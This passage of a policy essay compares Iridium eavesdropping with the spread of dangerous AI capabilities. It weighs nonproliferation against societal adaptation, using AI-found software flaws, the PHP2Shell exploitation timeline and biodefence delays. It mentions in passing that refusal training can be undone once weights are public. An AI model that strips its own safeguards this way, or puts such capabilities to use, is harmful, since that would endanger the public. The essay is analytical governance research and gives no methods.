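The premises about Iridium are well supported, and they don't depend on what Motorola's engineers believed in 1990, which is the most doubtful part of the usual story. If the engineers left out encryption from habit or to save money, the calls were just as exposed.

The argument relies most heavily on the claim that the same forces act on AI. Evidence for that claim has to come from AI itself, such as the falling cost of training and the months-long lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Iridium adds fairly little to this evidence. It mainly provides a complete example, from a confident claim to a public failure, of something that has only partly happened with AI.

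The conclusion is also too strong. If cheaper equipment and published solutions can end scarcity, it follows only that they may do so for AI. Many good arguments from analogy have conclusions this modest. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid listed ways in which other planets resemble the Earth and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" they had inhabitants.

Iridium is a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that what is hard today always stays hard. It can't show that every such barrier eventually falls, and enriched uranium is a counterexample to that claim so far because it is still hard to produce. Showing that these barriers usually fall would require knowing how often they fail, and nobody has that figure.

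People usually argue only that a barrier of difficulty will last long enough to be useful, and Iridium is weak evidence against that claim. Its ordinary users had about sixteen years of fairly good privacy from amateurs, far longer than any lag researchers have measured between closed and open-weight AI models.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found the same problem of reasoning from one case. But Hatz thinks such comparisons can be valuable even when the two technologies are very different, partly as warnings about what won't work. For example, Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime security. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences between Iridium and AI can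 be useful in the same way, because they suggest where AI is likely to follow a different course.

### Iridium had a remedy

Encryption made it unnecessary to keep receivers scarce. A caller using one of the Defense Department's encryption sleeves didn't have to worry about how cheaply an eavesdropper could buy a radio. Jedermann and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone who has to use Iridium for something sensitive add end-to-end encryption and assume that somebody is listening to every call.

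No single measure would make it safe for everyone to have a dangerous AI capability. Repairing one software flaw leaves the others. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps only until somebody with the weights undoes the training. Vaccines and checks on DNA orders could make a biological attack less harmful or harder to carry out, but neither would remove the danger. People also can't opt out of an epidemic in the way that Iridium users can protect their own calls.

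Losing scarcity would therefore be worse for AI than it was for Iridium, but the lack of a remedy also makes relying on scarcity more reasonable for now. Iridium deserves criticism for presenting difficulty as protection because it had a better option, whereas an AI developer that keeps its weights closed may not have one.

The remedy also helped Iridium's users less than one might expect, because most of them probably never adopted it. If somebody finds an equally good remedy for a dangerous AI capability, it will help only if people use it.

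### Who can see the misuse

Iridium cannot count or stop its eavesdroppers, but a company that hosts an AI model can count its customers and stop them from using it. In this respect, scarcity should last longer for hosted AI than it did for Iridium, as long as the company looks for misuse and recognises it.

This advantage disappears when the weights are public, because open-weight AI is outside central control by design, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out.

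One remaining difference is that developers publish weights on a known date, so defenders know when the capability became available to everyone, whereas Iridium's users still don't know when an outsider first read their messages. Stolen weights are more like Iridium in this respect, since a thief has good reason to keep quiet.

### A target that changes

Eavesdroppers could take as long as they needed, because Iridium's radio link hardly changed.

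Most software changes much faster than the Iridium system did, and defenders can use better models to repair it. An old model can therefore become less dangerous without changing, because the flaws it could find may be fixed within months. Iridium receivers did not become less dangerous in this way.

This only helps where somebody makes the repairs. Hospitals and factories often keep machines running for years after the last update, which leaves them in much the same position as an old Iridium handset.

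In biology, the target is the human body, whose defences change slowly unless someone develops a vaccine or treatment. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 will probably be almost as dangerous in 2030. Biology resembles Iridium more than cybersecurity does, because attackers can spend years on the same problem.

### Results that need scale

One cheap receiver is enough to listen to Iridium. A thousand would cover more of the world, but they wouldn't reveal what an encrypted call contains. But running many more copies of an AI model can produce results that a few copies can't.

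OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a good example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its AI system proved that a flow can break down even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The company began on 1 September 2026 with an unreleased model. It set groups of AI agents to work on several famous problems and told some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove they don't. The agents could run code and exchange messages within their group.

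Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them this solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

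If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent a century, assuming it could solve the problem at all. The easier problem took only about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months for one agent.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives also put the cost in the millions of dollars.

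Governments and large companies can pay that much, but most criminals can't. Ord similarly argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if models need a lot of computing power to run well, open-weight models matter somewhat less, and so does protecting closed weights from theft. The abstract of an earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), lacks the word "somewhat". Adding it was sensible, because if the price of running a model falls tenfold a year, a $6.5 million project costs $65,000 two years later.

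A small team may also need much less computing power if it has good ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had a computer-checked proof of a closely related result by 22 August, before OpenAI's project began. The two used AI models from several companies. Both their team and OpenAI's relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed.

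Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. That was about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but it isn't evidence that the work was cheap, because Tao describes heavy use of AI without giving the amount of computing, and Alpöge's employer has some of the world's best models.

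Scale also limits who can find a result, but not who can use it afterwards. Anyone can download the Navier–Stokes proof. If 10,000 agents found a way to attack widely used software, the finished code might run on a laptop. Some dangerous work also needs little computing, such as the Firefox attacks that cost roughly $1,000 each. Scale should delay the spread of the hardest new discoveries, but does much less to keep their results scarce.

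### Copying, and AI that helps to build AI

The Munich hobbyists' code and a model's weights are both files, so people can copy either perfectly. But each user of the code needs a radio and a clear view of the sky, and can receive only the signals that reach their location. A model can run on any suitable hardware, including rented computers in another country. The nuclear comparison doesn't cover this case well either, because released weights have no direct nuclear parallel, according to work Hatz cites.

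The weights also contain far more than one skill. A capable AI model can help work out the format of another satellite's signal, which an Iridium decoder can't do, and can also help build other AI models. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from its groups of agents. Each capable model that becomes public should therefore help outsiders reach any fixed level of ability sooner, even if the leading companies stay ahead.

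Far more people are also trying to reproduce AI capabilities than ever tried to decode Iridium. AI companies spend billions of dollars to match their competitors' models for ordinary commercial reasons. They can produce a model capable of cyberattacks even if they have no interest in them, because the skills that make a model good at repairing software also make it good at hacking.

All of this suggests that AI's barriers will fall faster than Iridium's did.

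### The size of the harm

Eavesdropping on a satellite phone can be deadly, for instance if it reveals a journalist's position in a war zone. Jedermann and colleagues also warn that false messages could send rescuers to the wrong place, and that some operators control remote pipelines and power grids over Iridium. But overhearing one call mostly harms the people involved in it, whereas a pathogen spreads by itself and an attack on widely used software can hit thousands of organisations at once.

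The greater the possible harm, the more confident we should be in a barrier before relying on it. A barrier with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That risk may be acceptable if the barrier protects pager messages, but hardly if it is meant to prevent a pandemic.

Iridium's users could also learn from a harmless demonstration. In 2015 Sec and schneider played a recording of their own group's call, and anyone alarmed by it could buy encryption. Researchers can also demonstrate a cyberattack safely, on a test network, but there is no safe way to demonstrate an epidemic.

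People try harder to prevent larger harms. No government restricted television tuners to protect satellite calls, but the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within days of their release. Such efforts could keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce for longer than cost and difficulty alone would. They may still be weaker than the efforts to control nuclear weapons because there is no agreement on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima, as several works in Hatz's review point out.

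### The differences side by side

| Feature | Iridium | AI | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy that makes scarcity unnecessary | Encryption | No single measure | Losing scarcity is worse for AI |
| Ability to see and stop misuse | None for eavesdropping | Good for hosted models, none for downloaded weights | Scarcity lasts longer, but only for hosted models |
| Changes in the target | Almost none since 1998 | Fast in most software, slow in human biology | Old models become less dangerous in cybersecurity, but hardly in biology |
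| Equipment needed | About $400 | From one graphics card to enough computing for 10,000 agents | Scarcity lasts longer for the hardest discoveries |
| Copying | Free code, but each listener needs a radio in the right place | Weights run on suitable hardware anywhere | Scarcity ends sooner for AI |
| Help from the technology itself | None | Models help people build other models | Scarcity ends sooner for AI |
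| People trying to overcome the barrier | A few hobbyists and some governments | Many well-funded companies | Scarcity ends sooner for AI |
| Possible harm | Usually limited to the people involved | Could spread to millions | Failure matters more, but governments also try harder to prevent it |

### The kind of scarcity most like Iridium's

Of compute, expertise and access, compute most closely resembles the Iridium barrier, particularly the inference compute needed to run a model whose weights are public. Demand from television viewers and computer users made Iridium's signals cheap to record and decode. Demand from video game players has done something similar for AI, since their graphics cards can also run fairly capable models. In both cases, ordinary customers paid for the improvement, and whoever relied on the barrier had no control over the price. Hesse and Bartha require this kind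 of shared connection in an analogy.

Training compute fits the comparison less well. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and AI companies buy so many of the best chips that their demand helps keep those chips scarce.

The comparison holds only partly for expertise. Like Iridium's signal format, the method for training reasoning models was secret until another team worked it out and published it. This is arguably the closest match, because the Munich hobbyists spent far more effort on reverse engineering than on the radio. But for anyone who already has a finished model, the remaining barrier is practical skill, such as laboratory work, and Iridium offers no evidence about how long that barrier will last.

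The comparison is weakest on access while a model's weights are closed, because Iridium's signal has always reached everyone beneath the satellite. Once a developer publishes the weights, its position is much more like Iridium's, because anyone can get the model and only equipment and skill limit what they can do with it.

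## What follows if scarcity is treated as temporary?

If a dangerous capability is likely to spread, governments and companies can try to delay this, prepare for it, or both. Writers on AI policy disagree mainly about how much effort to put into each.

### Preventing spread or preparing for it

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a prominent case for prevention with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta. They want governments to track advanced chips and keep model weights secure, and they want developers to build in safeguards against misuse. They hope to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, as nuclear nonproliferation does with bombs. They propose deterrence for rival states.

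In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that enough people want to do mass harm that somebody will try, that society isn't ready to stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks trying to prevent proliferation indefinitely would fail and would damage people's freedom.

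Toner's argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. A policy aimed at the frontier only has to cover the few most expensive training runs, but one meant to stop anyone from getting help with smallpox has to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, and such models keep getting cheaper to build. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective every year.

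Toner instead proposes using the **adaptation buffer**, the period after a capability first appears and before it spreads widely. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences, many of which don't involve AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) defended the idea. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. They point out that when worms began spreading across the internet, people responded with better testing, faster patching and rewards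 for reporting flaws rather than limits on who could own a computer.

They also call a government intervention extraordinary when it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government's withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June arguably did all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has a political weakness. One official can order a company to withdraw a model, but getting thousands of hospitals to update their computers takes money, legislation and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at all three. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". The 2026 essay is less optimistic about governments, calling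 their record on resilience underwhelming.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, and says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to cause a delay of "a few months, not years", but accept that this could help defenders. They still disagree about how long a delay can last and how much freedom is worth giving up for it.

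### What adaptation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of how to prepare. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models work at the first two stages. Adaptation starts from the assumption that the capability will spread and works at the other three, where people can avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

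The table applies this to cyberattacks and biological attacks. The cyberattack examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and most of the biological ones come from Toner.

| Type of measure | Cyberattack on a power grid | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful use | Detect intruders early and prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for DNA and control access to dangerous materials |
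| Defend against it | Find and patch software flaws | Vaccinate people in advance |
| Remedy the effects | Provide backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Detect outbreaks early, then distribute masks and treatments |

Planners can prepare remedies without knowing how the attack will happen, which is often not possible with the other measures. A hospital's generator works whether a hacker or a storm caused the power failure.

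Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and measuring the results. They warn that carrying out a response can be slow even when everyone knows what to do. In the case of smoking, decades passed between learning of the danger and acting on it.

### A test for delay

A delay is enough only if defences can be in place before it ends. Suppose planners first clearly foresee a capability at time K, attackers can widely use it from time S, and the defences take D to build and install. The delay is enough if:

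K + D ≤ S

There are therefore three ways to pass the test. Restrictions make S later, which is the aim of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Better forecasting makes K earlier, which Toner recommends as a way to lengthen the buffer. Investment in resilience makes D shorter, for instance by paying for staff and factories before anyone needs them.

The test also shows that whether a delay of months is useful depends on what must be done in that time. Five months is plenty of time to repair a web browser but very little to develop a vaccine.

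### Software: one patch is quick, thousands are not

Keeping Claude Mythos Preview closed gave defenders a head start of nearly five months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw found by the model.

Organisations then have to install the patch. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Two weeks plus 43 days is about two months, so a typical flaw can be patched well within the delay.

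But that median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed just 26% of the flaws that a US government list showed attackers were already exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. These flaws were the most urgent to fix, and the figures mostly predate the many flaws that AI has since found.

The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced some bug-reporting programmes to close.

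Anthropic had 26,153 findings by early September. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. At that rate, reporting the rest would take nearly four more years. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421.

Not all of these findings need a patch. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a firm that sells information about software flaws, but these figures come from Anthropic's own records. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers and that the industry's custom is to wait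 90 days. Withholding details for these reasons is reasonable, but it also makes the programme's benefits hard for outsiders to check.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker Claude model. So a delay that gave a well-staffed software company enough time was far too short for many volunteers.

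### What happened with PHP

A case from October shows that a patch can also start a new race. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that researchers at the security firm Calif found two critical flaws in August, through a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches came out on 21 October.

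They almost managed it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches. Many websites went offline as a precaution. The security firm GreyNoise runs deliberately vulnerable servers to see who attacks them. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts by 28 October, but only two succeeded, both that morning and from the same address.

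| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Delay from keeping Mythos Preview closed | Nearly 5 months |
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw | 2 weeks on average |
| Finding and patching the PHP flaws | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Fully installing a patch | 43 days (median) |
| First successful attack on GreyNoise's servers after the PHP patches | About 1 week |

GreyNoise sees only a small part of the internet, so other attackers may have succeeded sooner. Even by its figures, owners had about a week to install the patches, much less than the usual 43 days. The lag between closed and open-weight models doesn't help owners at this stage, because an open-weight model can turn a patch into an attack, as the Firefox experiment showed.

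According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, versions 8.1 and older receive no official patch, so owners of websites running them have to move to a newer version, which can break a site built for the old one.

Patching faster can also cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and US government agencies. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed one of them to the PHP repairs. After patching, some systems at the National Security Agency did "not come back up" as expected, and a network it uses for classified communication was offline on 17 November.

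Organisations test patches before installing them to prevent this kind of failure, and testing accounts for part of the 43 days. Skipping the tests reduces the risk of an attack but increases the risk that a patch will break the organisation's own systems. AI may eventually make testing and repair faster, though Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

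Software defence therefore can't rely entirely on patches arriving in time. Anthropic recommends measures that help whichever flaw an attacker uses, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of activity. These take work too, but an organisation can put them in place before anyone finds the next flaw.

### Biology: defences that take years

The delay in biology is about as short as in cybersecurity, but most of the defences take much longer.

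In **DNA synthesis screening**, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and what they order. The technology exists, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) suggests that AI could help by spotting malicious designs. Getting everyone to use screening has been much harder. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. President Biden ordered stronger rules in 2023, but they applied only to purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. A rule in one country also doesn't stop customers from ordering from another.

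**Vaccines** can't be ready in advance for a pathogen that nobody has seen. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record that built on years of earlier research. Most of the world then waited months longer for doses. Toner suggests investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, but researchers have been trying to develop a universal flu vaccine for decades.

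**Stockpiles** of masks and other protective equipment are quicker to build, because factories already make these products, but they are hard to keep full. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

If the deadline is the day a capable open-weight model appears, only the stockpiles have much chance of being ready. The real deadline is probably later, because an attacker also needs laboratory skill, which models didn't clearly give novices in the 2025 trial. But nobody knows how much later.

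Planners can also start earlier. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to do this. The laboratory trial later that year suggests she may have been early, but when defences take years to build, it is more useful for a warning to be early than precise.

### Two ways to be wrong

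Preparing for a dangerous AI capability to spread may prove unnecessary, because it may never spread or nobody may misuse it. But a society that relies on scarcity instead may have no defences when the scarcity ends. Iridium made this mistake when it replaced its satellites but kept the old radio link, and its older devices remain exposed.

Preparing for a threat that never arrives can do harm. In 1976 the US government feared a flu pandemic after an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, and doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people within about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder in roughly one in 100,000 recipients, and some of those affected died.

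Officials in 1976 could have made the vaccine and stored it until they saw the virus spreading, so preparing was arguably not the mistake. Measures that can be held in reserve, or that have other uses, waste much less if the danger doesn't appear. Masks and outbreak monitoring also help with natural epidemics, and patching a software flaw also stops human hackers from using it. Surveillance and licensing, however, burden people every day, and governments rarely give up such powers quickly.

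A rough calculation shows when preparing is worth the money. Let p be the chance that the capability spreads and someone uses it for a major attack, H the cost of that attack, and e the share of the damage that defences would prevent. Preparing pays if it costs less than p × e × H. If the chance is 5%, the attack would cost $1 trillion and defences would prevent a fifth of the damage, it is worth spending up to $10 billion:

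0.05 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

These inputs are only illustrative, and nobody has a reliable value for p. But the benefit can be large even when the attack is unlikely and the defences stop only a small part of it. Counting other uses of the defences would raise the figure.

Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A government can stop buying masks if the danger recedes, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or bring back the victims of an epidemic. This favours preparing early and being cautious about releasing a capability.

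### "It will spread anyway"

Withholding a capability now can be worthwhile even if it will eventually spread, because when it spreads also matters. People sometimes argue that eventual spread makes withholding pointless, but by the same reasoning medicine would be pointless because everyone eventually dies.

How much withholding a model helps defenders depends on how much sooner its release would spread the capability. Withholding it gives them one extra week if a competitor would publish a similar model next week, and five extra months if the competitor needs that long.

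The prediction may also be wrong. Toner and Rob Wiblin, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, discussed a plan to sell hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. American companies defended the plan by arguing that China would otherwise make the same deal. Wiblin objected that China couldn't make the chips, and Toner agreed. China does produce some AI chips, but it is far from having that many comparable ones to spare. The companies also had a lot of money at stake, which is a good reason to check whether China could have supplied the chips.

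When several developers reason this way, they can bring about the spread they predict. Each releases its model because it expects the others to, though all of them might have waited if they had trusted one another. Even then, one impatient developer can end the wait by releasing its own model, so a company's restraint achieves less when its rivals are close behind.

Releasing a capability early can have good reasons behind it, such as reaching volunteers whom a restricted programme leaves out, but a developer can often get part of that benefit by giving defenders access first. The fact that a capability is likely to spread strengthens the case for preparing and weakens the case for restrictions that only make sense if they are permanent, but it doesn't show that the developer should publish now.

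### Capabilities with no defence

The strongest objection to Toner's approach is that some capabilities may have no adequate defence. If a model could help someone create a pathogen that spreads easily and resists every known treatment, a few months of preparation might achieve little. Prolonging scarcity would then seem the only option.

Most attacks are likely to have some defence. Masks and clean air reduce the spread of an airborne pathogen even if no vaccine exists, and controls on materials may stop someone from making the pathogen. But a defence that reduces deaths from ten million to five million is still inadequate. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail, particularly if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together.

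When D is very long or unknown, the planning test supports stronger restrictions. The most reliable restriction is not to create the capability. For example, developers can leave dangerous virology out of a model's training data, although Bernardi and colleagues point out that this may also hinder students and scientists working on cures. Leaving it out works only if other developers do the same.

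Restrictions are harder to maintain once a capability exists, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that safeguards like those for nuclear material are no longer enough because people can run capable models on their own hardware.

Imperfect restrictions can still help. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the treaty still mattered. Hardly any state would admit to having biological weapons, and scientists couldn't work on them openly, which probably made the weapons much less important in world affairs. A ban on certain AI capabilities might similarly keep respectable companies and most researchers away from them, even if a few governments cheated. It would do less to stop a terrorist with a downloaded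 model, because terrorists don't care about being respectable.

Prolonging scarcity is reasonable for a capability with no good defence, and it may justify restrictions that would be excessive for hacking tools. The extra time is most valuable if people use it to look for a defence. Otherwise, they will still lack one when the scarcity ends, and many more people will have the capability.
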